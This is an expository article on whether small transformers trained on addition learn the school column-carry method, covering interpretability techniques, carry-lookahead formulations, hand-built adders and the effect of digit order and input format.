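# Column addition with carries as a hypothesis about how small transformers add

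## Column addition, carries and how a small transformer writes an answer

Column addition, the written method schools teach for adding whole numbers, means writing one number under the other, adding each column starting from the right, and carrying a 1 to the next column whenever a column comes to 10 or more. A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models. Since the early 2020s, several researchers have trained very small transformers to do almost nothing except add, then studied their internal workings to see how they produce answers. The obvious guess is that a network that adds correctly has learned column addition by itself.

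### Two sums worked by hand

To add 47 and 38, we number the columns from the right, starting at 0, so the units are column 0 and the tens are column 1. We call the matching answer digits A0, A1 and so on. In column 0, 7 + 8 = 15. The column's *base sum* is 5, which is the sum of its two digits modulo 10 (with any ten dropped), ignoring any carry from the right. The column also has a *make-carry*, a yes-or-no property, because its two digits alone sum to at least 10. A0 is therefore 5, and a 1 goes to column 1. There, 4 + 3 gives a base sum of 7 and no make-carry, but the column receives a *carry-in* of 1, so A1 is 8 and the answer is 85.

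The sum 445 + 555 shows most of what is hard about addition. Column 0 holds 5 + 5, which has a base sum of 0 and makes a carry. Column 1 holds 4 + 5 = 9, which produces no carry on its own, but the carry-in raises it to 10, so A1 is 0 and a 1 moves on to column 2. The same thing happens there, so the 1 ends up in column 3 and the answer is 1000. A carry that passes like this through one or more columns summing to 9 is a *cascade*. Lowering only the rightmost digit of the first number by one gives 444 + 555 = 999, which changes every digit of the answer. In the worst case, then, the leftmost digit can't be determined without taking the rightmost column into account.

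The school method deals with this by working from right to left, adding each column only after the one before it is done. An electronic circuit that uses the same procedure is called a ripple-carry adder. *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, 2024) calls the procedure the carrying over algorithm.

People use column addition on paper, but according to *Standard Algorithms for Addition and Subtraction*, a guide for teachers from the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, adults do most of their everyday mathematics in their heads or with the help of technology. The guide says pupils should master column addition in fourth grade but are unlikely to invent it unaided, so teachers have to teach it directly. A small transformer isn't taught the method. It also gets far more practice than any child, which limits the comparison, but the guide still gives a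 reason to be less sure that column addition is the natural method for a learner to find.

### The parts of a small transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of *tokens*, the units its designers split the input into. In the addition experiments, every digit is one token. Kruthoff's networks, for example, use twelve tokens: the ten digits, the plus sign and the equals sign. Training "from scratch" means the network's parameters, its internal numbers, start out random, and training adjusts them until the correct answer digits become the most probable output. The training data contains only questions and their answers, with no ordinary text or explanation of place value.

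The first operation turns each token into a vector called its *embedding*, which is a list of numbers (128 in Kruthoff's models). A transformer usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). Without some such signal, the network would treat its input as an unordered collection of tokens and could not distinguish 47 from 74.

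From then on, each position has a running vector, which is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It does no processing itself. Layers pass information to later layers through it. This is convenient for researchers studying a network, because they can inspect the vector between any two operations.

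*Attention heads* are one of the two kinds of working part. At each position a head computes a query vector q, and for every position t that it may draw on, a key vector k_t and a value vector v_t. It then gives position t the weight

α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all the positions available. The weights add up to 1. The head takes the weighted average of the value vectors, and a further matrix shapes the result before it enters the residual stream. In 47 + 38 the 4 and the 3 stand three tokens apart, and only attention can bring them together: as Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, point out, heads are the only components that move information between positions. A plot of the weights therefore shows which digits a position drew on, though not what the network worked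 out from them.

The other kind of part is the *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron), which treats each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, typically sets the negative results to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the outcome to the residual stream. Setting negative results to zero lets the layer do more than mix its inputs in fixed proportions. Once attention has put information about a 7 and an 8 in one place, an MLP layer can turn it into something like "5, with a carry". MLP layers are harder to interpret than attention, so Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their analysis. At the end, the network converts the vector at an answer position into a score for each token and outputs the token with the highest score.

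A *layer* is one round of attention followed by an MLP. The heads within a layer run in parallel and cannot use one another's results, so what a head computes in the first layer cannot reach another position before the second. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps can depend on one another. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) notes that a transformer with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of attention operations, whatever the length of its input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) explain in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, such a network cannot solve certain step-by-step problems for inputs of every length, but may solve them up to a maximum length that grows quickly with the number of layers.

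Adding two ten-digit numbers by the school method takes ten steps in sequence, but the specialised networks in these addition studies have between one and four layers. If each layer moves a carry one column, a two-layer network cannot move it through ten columns in a single pass. The network could still add exactly by another method. Chip designers, for example, have long used circuits that compute many carries at once. A shallow network that adds long numbers correctly is therefore probably not following the school method literally.

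### Decoders and encoders

In a *decoder* transformer, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026), whereas in an *encoder*, every token attends to every other. The mechanical difference is small. A decoder sets the attention scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before computing the weights, which makes their weights zero.

A decoder writes its answer one token at a time and takes each token back as input before it produces the next. If it writes the highest digit first, as people do, then after "445+555=" it must immediately produce the 1 of 1000, although that 1 depends on the units column. Quirke and Barez, whose network is a decoder of this sort, concluded that it "can't use the human process". This is plainly right about the order in which the digits come out, but it is less clear that it settles the order of the internal computation.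 The whole question is available at the equals sign, so a network with enough layers might resolve the carries before it writes anything. It could even start earlier, since both hundreds digits are available two tokens before the last units digit. Having the network write the units digit first removes the conflict between the order of the output and the order of the carries. Digit order is one of several format choices that researchers make before training starts.

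Kruthoff's main models are encoders. The input for a three-digit sum is ten tokens long: three digits, a plus sign, three more digits and three equals signs, which serve as blanks for A2, A1 and A0. Three blanks are enough because Kruthoff keeps to sums below 1000. The network fills all three in the same pass. No digit has to come first, which removes the decoder's difficulty, but the position for A1 cannot use a finished A0, so any carry has to be passed through the layers. Results about encoders may not hold for decoders, so Kruthoff also trained small decoders to check.

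### Four ways to look inside

*Ablation* means replacing one component's output with zero, or with its average over many questions, and checking which answers become wrong. If sums without carries still come out right, but sums with a carry come out one too low in the column that should have received it, the component probably had something to do with carrying. Zero is the cruder replacement because it can push the network into a state that never occurred in training. The average keeps the typical signal and removes only what varied from question to question. Kruthoff uses zeros, and Quirke and Barez use both. Ablation is known to miss heads that do the same job, because removing just one of them changes little. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) describe this problem in networks that also subtract, where ablation had missed heads that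 mattered only as a group.

*Patching*, which some papers call an interchange intervention, allows a sharper test. An experimenter runs the network on 47 + 31, which is 78 and involves no carry, and on 47 + 38, which does involve a carry. The experimenter then copies one internal activation, the vector that some component outputs, from the second run into the first. If that activation represents the carry into column 1 and nothing else, the answer to 47 + 31 should change from 78 to 88. The hypothesis predicts this specific error, and few other explanations would. A narrower variant copies only what one component passes to one other component, and so tests a single connection.

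A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, trained separately from the network, that compares a weighted sum of the entries in an internal vector with a threshold. To look for the carry-in of column 1, researchers collect vectors from thousands of sums, label each with the true carry-in, fit the probe and test it on new sums. High accuracy shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that any later part of the network uses it.

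*Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Kruthoff takes 20,000 sums, records the vectors after each attention and MLP step, and plots them along the two leading directions, colouring each point by the carry pattern of its sum. If sums with a carry and sums without one form separate clouds, the network represents them differently at that stage. PCA doesn't use the carry labels, so the separation can't come from fitting to them, as it could with a careless probe. But the directions that vary most may not be the ones that matter. In some of Kruthoff's runs, the carry appeared in a lesser direction instead of the leading two.

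Quirke and colleagues report medium confidence in PCA and probes, and medium to high confidence in ablation and patching. That ordering seems right, because a claim about what causes an answer needs evidence from changing the network, as ablation and patching do, while PCA and probes only observe it.

### Why addition, and what there is to find out

Quirke and colleagues chose addition because explanations of how a network does it can be checked. For most of what networks learn, nobody knows what a correct procedure would look like, so it is hard to tell whether a proposed explanation describes the real mechanism or is merely plausible. For addition, a computer can supply the right answer to any problem, and people know at least one exact method. They also know that the method is hardest to carry out when a carry passes through many columns in a row. A researcher can therefore predict what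 a given mechanism should do with a given sum.

Addition also lets researchers rule out memorising. There are 10 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers if leading zeros are allowed. Quirke and Barez trained their network on about 1.8 million of these pairs, roughly one in 5,500, yet it had a low error on questions in general. The later networks of Quirke and colleagues have around 10 million parameters, or one for every thousand questions. This argument is much weaker for three-digit numbers. Kruthoff's complete set has only 500,500 sums, and a network might store a good part of them, so the evidence against memorising has to come from the 70 per cent of sums that Kruthoff held back from training.

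Ruling out memorisation doesn't show which method the network uses, and neither does a perfect score, because every exact method gives the same answers. The method could be an unfamiliar one. Quirke and Barez cite Nanda and colleagues, who analysed a small transformer trained on modular addition, where totals wrap round like hours on a clock. That transformer converted the numbers into rotations about a circle, a method not taught in school.

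A network that adds correctly may not use the method people use. The school method computes base sums, make-carries and carry-ins, and combines them from right to left. Kruthoff thought it reasonable to expect a transformer to use at least part of this method, since attention is well suited to bringing together digits in separate positions. The limits on layers and writing order mainly affect the sequence of steps, so a network could compute all the same pieces but combine them in a different order.

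## Stating the carry method as sub-tasks a network could perform

To find a carry inside a network, researchers first need a rule that gives its value for every sum. Without that rule, they can't label data for a probe or predict which wrong answer a patching experiment should produce. So they rewrite column addition as a few variables, each with a definite value in every column.

### The recurrence for digits and carries

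Let D_i and D'_i be the two digits in column i, and let c_i be the carry-in of that column. Nothing enters the units column, so c_0 = 0. The school method applies two rules to each column in turn, starting from the right:

A_i = (D_i + D'_i + c_i) mod 10

c_{i+1} = 1 if D_i + D'_i + c_i ≥ 10, otherwise 0

A carry is never larger than 1, because the largest possible column sum is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. When both numbers have n digits, the leading answer digit A_n is the last carry, c_n.

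Written like this, each carry depends on the one before it, but most columns don't need to wait. If a column's digits sum to 10 or more, it sends out a carry whatever comes in. If they sum to 8 or less, it never does, since a carry-in raises the total to 9 at most. Only a column that sums to exactly 9 depends on its carry-in. Write M_i for the make-carry of column i, and N_i for the yes-or-no fact that column i sums to 9. Then

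c_{i+1} = M_i or (N_i and c_i)

and replacing c_i by its own formula, over and over, gives

c_{i+1} = M_i or (N_i and M_{i−1}) or (N_i and N_{i−1} and M_{i−2}) or …

Under this formula, a column produces a carry if the first column that doesn't sum to 9, starting from that column and moving right, sums to 10 or more. If every column down to the units sums to 9, there is no carry. Each M and each N depends on a single digit pair, so a network doesn't have to compute them one after another. A network could also keep only the first one or two terms and still be right most of the time. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 make a carry and 10 sum to 9, so on random digits each further term matters about a tenth as often as the one before.

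### Splitting the work into sub-tasks

Quirke and Barez name five sub-tasks. Base Add, Make Carry 1 and Make Sum 9 each work on one digit pair and compute the base sum, M_i and N_i respectively. (The paper prints the condition for Make Sum 9 as a sum of 0, an evident misprint for 9.) The other two link columns. Use Carry 1 adds the carry from the column on the right to the current column's sum. Use Sum 9 passes a carry on when a column sums to 9 and the column on its right made a carry. It therefore spans three columns, which make, pass on and receive the carry. The sum 445 + 555 needs Use Sum 9 twice in a row.

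They intend the framework to cover what any correct addition algorithm must do. That claim is too strong, because at least one exact hand-built adder, described below, computes none of the carry variables.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, reuse these sub-tasks under slightly different names and add a formula for each answer digit. With S_j for the sum of the two digits in column j, ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down, and the roundings that the formula needs written in, it amounts to

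A_i = (S_i + ⌊S_{i−1}/10⌋ + ⌊(⌊S_{i−2}/10⌋ + S_{i−1} mod 10)/10⌋) mod 10.

The last term is 1 exactly when column i−1 sums to 9 and column i−2 makes a carry. The formula keeps two terms of the long expansion and drops the rest, so it fails whenever a carry has to pass through two or more columns that sum to 9. Qiu and colleagues say a transformer needs three digit pairs to get a digit right, though they also note that three adjacent columns are not enough for cascades.

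Kruthoff divides the school method into four steps: add the digits in each column, determine which sums reach 10, determine where a carried 1 has to go, and add it. Cascading carries make only the third step difficult, and the list doesn't specify how a network would do it. The step is easier on Kruthoff's three-digit sums because every total stays below 1000, so the highest digit is A2 and a carry can reach it through at most one column that sums to 9. The formula of Qiu and colleagues is exact on all of these sums, so a perfect score on them can't distinguish the school method from a truncated method that would fail on longer numbers. Kruthoff's four-digit sums can distinguish the two, since a carry may pass through two such columns on its way to A3.

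Kruthoff also compares the trained network with a *full adder*, the circuit that adds one column of a binary sum. *Adding numbers with spiking neural circuits on neuromorphic hardware* (von Seeler, Offenberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A half adder takes two bits and produces a sum bit and a carry bit, while a full adder also accepts a carry-in. Two half adders make a full adder. The first adds the two input bits, and the second adds the carry-in to the result. In decimal, the first half adder would produce the base sum and the make-carry. The second would add the carry-in to the base sum and would produce a carry only when the base sum is 9 and the carry-in is 1, which is the "N_i and c_i" term of the recurrence.

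In Kruthoff's comparison, the network's first layer corresponds to the first half adder, the second layer's attention to the wiring that takes carries to the next column, and the final MLP to the gate that adds the carry-in. Removing that gate from a full adder leaves the uncorrected base sum, so the comparison can be tested by removing the final MLP, which should produce digits that are one too low wherever a carry was due. Kruthoff calls the comparison rough. It fits cascades least well, because a row of full adders is a ripple-carry adder, and two layers are too few to run one over many columns.

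### A third label for columns that sum to 9

Quirke and colleagues replace the yes-or-no make-carry with a three-state carry, which they write ST. A column gets the label 1 if its digits sum to 10 or more, 0 if they sum to 8 or less, and U, for undecided, if they sum to 9. The units column is an exception. It has no carry-in, so a 9 there counts as 0. (The printed formula gives the units column a 0 whatever its digits are, which would contradict the paper's own examples.)

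A rule called TriAdd combines two labels, where X belongs to the higher column and Y to the lower:

TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X is U, otherwise X.

The resolved carry out of column 2, written SV2, is TriAdd(TriAdd(ST2, ST1), ST0). In 555 + 448, the columns sum to 9, 9 and 13 from left to right, so their labels are U, U and 1. TriAdd(U, U) is U, and TriAdd(U, 1) is 1, so the method produces the highest answer digit, 1, before any other digit. Each remaining digit is the base sum of its column plus the resolved carry from the column on its right, modulo 10.

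Quirke and colleagues ran this procedure as an ordinary computer program on a million sums and got no errors. One can also argue that it must be exact, because TriAdd returns the first label from the left that isn't U, which is the same as moving right past every 9.

They describe their algorithm as novel, but its carry rule is the one in carry-lookahead adders, the chip circuits that compute many carries at once. In the usual terms, a binary column *kills* a carry if both its bits are 0, *generates* one if both are 1, and *propagates* one if exactly one bit is 1. Zuo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixAgent*, describe the combining step for prefix adders, a family of fast circuits based on the same idea. Each column, or block of neighbouring columns, has a generate signal G and a propagate signal P. A higher block (G, P) and the lower block (G', P') beside it combine into

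(G or (P and G'), P and P').

For decimal addition, the labels 1, U and 0 correspond to the pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). If the higher block is (0, 1), the result is the lower block's label, (G', P'). Otherwise, the result is the higher block's label. This rule is TriAdd in a different notation, with 0, 1 and U standing for kill, generate and propagate.

Like the circuit operator, TriAdd is associative, so TriAdd(X, TriAdd(Y, Z)) always equals TriAdd(TriAdd(X, Y), Z). If X is 0 or 1, both sides equal X, and if X is U, both equal TriAdd(Y, Z). Swapping labels can change the result, since TriAdd(0, 1) is 0 and TriAdd(1, 0) is 1. The columns must therefore stay in order, but a network may group them in any way. Ten labels can be grouped in 4,862 ways for the top carry alone. For a complete 16-bit adder, Zuo and colleagues put the number of possible designs at about 10^48.

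The school method is one of these groupings. Working TriAdd(ST3, TriAdd(ST2, TriAdd(ST1, ST0))) from the inside out resolves the carry from column 0, then passes it through column 1, and so on, so every intermediate result is a definite 0 or 1. Grouping from the left gives intermediate results that may still be undecided, which suits a decoder. When a decoder reaches the tens digit of the second number, it has both digits of every column except the units. It can combine the labels of those columns and hold the result until the units digit arrives. Quirke and colleagues define SV2 by grouping from the left, while their appendix works through a five-digit sum by grouping from the right, but the two versions always agree.

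Shallow networks have reason to use other groupings that take fewer rounds. Combining neighbouring columns in pairs, then pairs of pairs, resolves the top carry of a ten-digit sum in four rounds, compared with nine when columns join one at a time. Attention might need even fewer. If an earlier layer has labelled the columns, a head can read off the resolved carry in one step by giving almost no weight to columns labelled U and strongly favouring the nearest of the others.

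The names in these studies correspond as follows.

| Variable in column i | Definition | Quirke and Barez | Kruthoff | Quirke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base sum | (D_i + D'_i) mod 10 | Base Add | Add the digits | SA |
| Make-carry | D_i + D'_i ≥ 10 | Make Carry 1 | Find sums of 10 or more | SC |
| Sum of 9 | D_i + D'_i = 9 | Make Sum 9 | No separate step | ST = U |
| Carry-in | c_i | Use Carry 1 and Use Sum 9 | Find where a 1 must go | SV of column i−1 |
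| Answer digit | (base sum + c_i) mod 10 | Use Carry 1 and Use Sum 9 | Add the carried 1 | A |

### Four methods on one sum

The sum 555 + 448 distinguishes between some candidate methods but not others. From left to right, its columns add up to 0, 9, 9 and 13, counting the empty thousands column.

| Method | A3 | A2 | A1 | A0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Full lookahead | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
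| Two-column lookahead | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| One-column lookahead | 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

In 445 + 555, the school method carries a 1 from the units column through the two columns that sum to 9. Full lookahead gets the same digits from the labels U, U, 1.

A one-column lookahead checks only whether the next column down makes a carry. It corrects A1 but leaves A2 at 9 and A3 at 0. A two-column lookahead also checks the column below that if the next column sums to 9. This corrects A2, because column 1 sums to 9 and column 0 makes a carry. It doesn't correct A3, because columns 2 and 1 both sum to 9 and the lookahead stops before it reaches column 0.

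Wrong answers can therefore show how many columns to the right a truncated method checks for carries. Quirke and Barez's pseudocode for their one-layer network uses a two-column lookahead, which would answer 555 + 446 with 0001. Quirke and colleagues report the answer as 0901, which matches a one-column lookahead. However, a one-layer, five-digit network in the later study got 12,621 sums in a million wrong. On random digits, a two-column lookahead would get 13,500 wrong and a one-column lookahead about 174,000. The error rate therefore suggests a two-column lookahead, despite the 0901 example.

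Random sums are a poor test of a longer lookahead. A five-column lookahead would make 0.2 errors on average over 10,000 random ten-digit sums, so it would most likely get a perfect score. Detecting its limit requires sums chosen for their long cascades.

The school method and full lookahead are both exact, so they differ only in their intermediate values, and patching can sometimes reveal the difference. For example, in 555 + 443 = 998, the carry into column 2 is 0, and we can patch in the 1 from 555 + 448. The school method uses this carry to compute the next one, so A2 becomes 0, the carry passes through the 9 in column 2, and the answer becomes 1098. If the network instead computes each resolved carry separately, using the column labels, only A2 changes and the answer becomes 0098. This test can't distinguish the school method from lookahead designs that reuse one resolved carry to compute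 the next, because those would also give 1098.

### Adders built by hand

People can also set a network's weights by hand to test whether its architecture can implement a method. Two hidden units are enough to compute the make-carry. Let r(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, which is the operation an MLP layer typically applies. For a digit sum s, r(s − 9) − r(s − 10) is 0 for every whole number up to 9 and 1 from 10 upwards.

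von Seeler and colleagues built binary adders from artificial neurons that fire when their weighted input reaches a threshold, and ran them on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. Their sequential adder is a ripple-carry design. Each carry neuron fires if at least two of its three inputs (the two bits and the incoming carry) are 1. Adding n-bit numbers takes n + 1 time steps and 2n neurons. Their fastest parallel adder takes two steps at any length it supports. Each of its carry neurons weights all the lower bits by place value and fires if the total is at least 2^{i+1}, so no carry passes between neurons. The number of connections grows with n², though, and the largest weight doubles with every added bit, which limits this version to 16 bits on the chip. A design that works in groups of columns takes three steps and handles 42 bits. A shallow transformer faces a similar trade: it can avoid a long series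 of steps if it can represent large differences in weight precisely enough.

For transformers, the best collection of examples comes from AdderBoard, a contest that Papailiopoulos started in early 2026 to find the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers. An entry must get at least 99 per cent of 10,000 random sums right, and is also tested on ten edge cases, including the longest carry chains. The network must write its answer one token at a time. Entrants may reverse the digits, but the surrounding code may not pair up digits or track carries. Papailiopoulos lists trained and hand-coded networks separately. By spring 2026 the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 parameters and got every test sum right. In October, Ganesan (2026) reported in *Infinity Machine* that an AI research agent had built a five-parameter transformer that also passed all 10,010 tests.

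Such small networks are possible partly because a carry is so little information. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, estimates that a recurrent network, which applies the same step again and again, could add with fewer than 10 parameters, using one neuron for the current digit and one for the carry. A transformer has no such loop within a single pass, but writing an answer token by token supplies one. If the units digit comes first, the network can recover each carry from the digit it has just written. Rearranging the recurrence gives

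D_{i−1} + D'_{i−1} − A_{i−1} = 10c_i − c_{i−1}

which is 9 or 10 if column i−1 sent out a carry and 0 or −1 if it did not. One threshold settles it, however long the cascade.

The contest's rules make these networks look somewhat smaller than they are, because a weight used in several places counts once and fixed position signals don't count. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes one hand-built entry with 36 parameters, or 95 if every non-zero weight counts. Both figures are far below the roughly 10 million parameters in the networks of Quirke and colleagues.

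That 36-parameter adder is also the exact method that uses no carry variables. It writes the highest digit first. Its attention weights shrink tenfold from one place to the next, which lets it combine both numbers into a single running total. It subtracts the digits already written from this total, and at each place it picks the largest digit that fits into what remains. For 555 + 448 the total is 1003, so it writes 1, has 3 left, and then writes 0, 0 and 3. It never computes a column sum, a make-carry or a cascade. The total needs at least 11 reliable decimal digits, and ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven, so the design uses double precision.

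A hand-coded network, as Papailiopoulos puts it, is a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not training would find that solution. Training changes the weights in small steps meant to reduce the current error, and there may be no series of such steps leading to a solution that works only when several weights are right together. The builder of the 36-parameter adder doubts that training could feasibly find that design, because its very large output scores would probably make training unstable and almost nobody trains in double precision.

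The contest results also show a gap, since the smallest trained entry on the list had 62 parameters when the smallest hand-coded one had 10. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a network with 57, trained from random weights to a perfect test score. Success also depended on the training questions. With about 75 parameters, roughly one random start in ten learned to add at first. After Zarechnev greatly increased the share of carry-rich sums and phased them out on a fixed schedule, all three starts succeeded, though three is a small sample. Most of the earlier runs failed to find exact addition even though an architecture of nearly the same size could represent it.

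## Choosing the digit order and the input format

The researcher chooses how to write an addition problem as a row of tokens. The answer to 555 + 448 can appear as 1003 or, reversed, as 3001, with or without leading zeros and with or without spaces between the digits. Since a decoder can use only earlier tokens, the format determines what information is available for each answer digit, and therefore whether the decoder could follow the school method even in principle.

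### What each answer digit depends on

In the plain format, the first answer digit can depend on every digit of the question. Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* using a number made of nines. The sum 999 + 000 is 0999 when written with four digits. Changing any one digit of 000 to a 1 makes the answer 1000, 1009 or 1099, so the first digit changes from 0 to 1. A network that ignores even one digit of the question must therefore get some sum wrong. The first digit is the carry out of the leftmost column, so a plain-format decoder has to begin with the digit that the school method computes last.

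That is the worst case, but a two-column lookahead gets nearly all random five-digit sums right. The plain format therefore makes an exact method harder to learn, while a model can still easily score well without one.

Lee and colleagues also prove a lemma about the reversed format: an adder that writes the units digit first needs the two digits in each column and the carry from the right. The carry isn't among the tokens, so a decoder has to work it out from the question and the answer digits so far. The two digits in a column determine the carry out of it unless they sum to 9, in which case the answer digit written there determines it. Let S_i be the sum of the two digits in column i, c_i the carry into it and A_i its answer digit. When S_i = 9, A_i = (9 + c_i) mod 10, so a carry-in of 0 gives an answer digit of 9 and no carry-out, while a carry-in of 1 gives an answer digit of 0 and a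 carry-out of 1.

Column i produces a carry exactly when S_i ≥ 10, or when S_i = 9 and A_i = 0. The threshold test that works for hand-built adders expresses the same rule arithmetically.

In 555 + 448, the decoder first writes the units digit, 3. Column 0 sums to 13, so it sends a carry to column 1, and A1 is 0. Column 1 sums to 9 and its answer digit is 0, so it must have received a carry and sends one to column 2. Column 2 also sums to 9 and receives a carry, so A2 is 0 and A3 is 1. Each new digit depends on at most five others: its own pair, the pair to the right, and the answer digit just written. The decoder needs to go back only one column, however long the cascade, because the last written digit already reflects any carry from the columns to its right.

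*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives this rule as two lines of RASP-L, a programming language limited to operations that a transformer should be able to learn easily. The plain-format program is much longer because it has to find the end of each run of columns that sum to 9. The paper conjectures that tasks with short programs are easier to learn, and its reversed-format networks did train faster than its plain-format ones. The paper also prints the school method as an ordinary Python program, which tests each column sum without its carry-in, so it would miss every carry produced when a carry-in raises a column's sum from 9 to 10.

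### Plain, reversed and scratchpad formats compared

Lee and colleagues first tested the argument in 2023. They trained a decoder with six layers, six heads and about 10.6 million parameters from scratch, on sums of numbers up to 999. Their standard training set held 10,000 sums, chosen so that short numbers were not too rare and that sums with 0, 1, 2 and 3 carries appeared equally often. They compared four formats. Two use a *scratchpad*, in which the network writes intermediate steps before the answer. The detailed trace below follows a worked example in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), the earlier version of the paper. In the trace, A stands for an answer digit and C for a carry.

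| Format | 396 + 262 in this format | Training sums needed for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 396+262=658 | Not reached |
| Reversed | 396+262=856 | Over 4,000 |
| Simplified scratchpad | A->8, C->0, A->5, C->1, A->6, C->0, then 658 | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | Each step in full, such as 9+6+0=15, A->5, C->1, then 658 | 1,000 |

In the main comparison, networks using the plain digit order averaged 92.65 per cent accuracy, while those using the reversed order averaged 99.87 per cent. The gap grew when Lee and colleagues moved to ten-digit numbers.

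Those two percentages overstate the effect of digit order, because much of the gap between them comes from dollar signs. Lee and colleagues put one before and after every reversed sum but not around plain ones. When they added the signs to plain sums, accuracy rose from 88.17 to 97.76 per cent. Reversal still matters, since the remaining error rate of 2.24 per cent is about seventeen times the 0.13 per cent for reversed sums, and the networks trained on reversed sums also needed fewer examples.

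The scratchpads needed the fewest examples, but the reversed format needed the fewest training tokens. To find out whether the extra length alone was helping, Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with a repeated # or with random characters. The advantage shrank, so the content of the steps matters. That content is a problem for testing the carry hypothesis, because each C in the trace is the carry itself, and training therefore supplies the variable a researcher would otherwise search for.

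Later work has mostly confirmed that reversal helps with adding two numbers. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction*, trained small GPT-style networks on all 24 possible orders of a four-digit answer. The reversed order came first, with 99.99 per cent, and the plain order 18th, with 85.09. They compared the orders when the best one levelled off, so longer training might have closed part of the gap. With a pretrained model, the two orders came within half a point of each other.

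For two-digit multiplication, the reversed order dropped to fourth in the same study, behind an order that starts with the tens digit. Its success in addition therefore seems to depend on how addition's carries work rather than on a general benefit of writing backwards. However, *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation* (2025) describes an automatic search that recovered the reversed order for products of five-digit numbers and, with some starting sets of candidate orders, ten-digit numbers. The search failed on longer products, which were too hard to learn even in reverse.

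A cleaner comparison keeps the network fixed and changes only the order in which it fills in the answer. In *The Confidence Shortcut*, Kim and No (2026) did this with masked diffusion models, which learn to fill in blanked-out tokens and can therefore write an answer in any order. They trained a two-layer network with 350,000 parameters on 20,000 sums of 32-digit numbers. When it filled in the units first, the network got every test sum right, including 500 with a run of at least 28 columns summing to 9. When it first filled in the digit it was most confident about, as such models usually do, it got 99.2 per cent of those 500 right.

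That is only four errors. The figure rose to 9.2 per cent in a network that Kim and No had trained on partial answers chosen by confidence, but this network was also perfect when it went units first. In every error where the run of 9s ended below the top answer digit, the column just above the run was off by one, because the network had used the carry out of that column instead of the carry into it. Going units first doesn't help much if the network hasn't learned the column rule. Another training scheme, which put extra weight on digits the network already predicted well, produced a network that got only 3 per cent of the longest cascades right even when it went units first.

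The main exception comes from sums of four numbers. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained networks the same size as Lee and colleagues' on a million sums of the form a + b + c + d, with each number below 1000. The plain format converged faster than the reversed one, and even the reversed-format networks learned the highest digit first. The look-back rule still works with four numbers. The carry now ranges from 0 to 3, and because A_i − S_i equals the carry-in modulo 10, the written digit still identifies it exactly. The carry out is then ⌊(S_i + c_i)/10⌋. So the reversed format still allowed a short local rule, but the networks didn't learn any faster with it. Lee and colleagues mainly count how many distinct examples a network needs, while Zhao and colleagues count training steps with a million examples available, so reversal may reduce the data needed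 without always reducing training time.

### Digit tokens, padding, signs and blanks

Base sums and make-carries are computed from individual digits, so they are easiest to look for in a network that reads one token per digit. If a whole number is a single token, the input doesn't show that 47 is a 4 followed by a 7, and a network could learn two-digit sums as a large table without separating the columns. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a search for the carry in pretrained language models that add two-digit numbers. The results differed between models, probably because only Llama-3.1 reads multi-digit numbers as single tokens. The paper also raises the possibility that some of the models have no carry variable.

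With digit tokens, attention weights can at least show which columns a position draws on. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes four-layer, single-head transformers that learned two-digit addition, including one trained with a penalty that kept its attention sparse. In the sparse network, each answer digit attended to its own digit pair in the first layer, and the second layer handled any carry. The evidence is a handful of attention plots, which are consistent with the school method but don't really test it.

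Zero padding keeps each column in the same position. In every three-digit sum in this format, such as 112+029=0141, the two units digits are four tokens apart and A3 comes right after the equals sign. Without padding, the units digits are three tokens apart in 112+29 and four in 29+112, so the network has to determine how long each number is before it can pair any digits.

Padding raised the accuracy of Lee and colleagues' plain-format networks from 88.17 to 97.74 per cent. Without padding, a plain-format network got 97.0 per cent of sums right when both numbers had three digits, but only 72.8 per cent when both had one, and 27.8 per cent when it added a one-digit number to a two-digit one. Under the school method, sums with a single column should be the easiest. Lee and colleagues suspect that some short combinations were too rare in training, but trouble aligning the columns, which padding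 should reduce, would produce the same pattern. Alignment can't be the whole explanation, though, because the dollar signs helped just as much as padding without changing the numbers' lengths.

Labels are another way to mark the columns. In the reversed format of *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, 54 + 37 becomes a5b4+a3b7, and the answer is b1a9. The network can then find a column by matching labels instead of counting positions, which matters most for numbers longer than any in training. Padding and labels both show the network which digits belong to the same column, so if a padded network shows a staircase pattern, it has learned to pair the right digits without having to infer place value.

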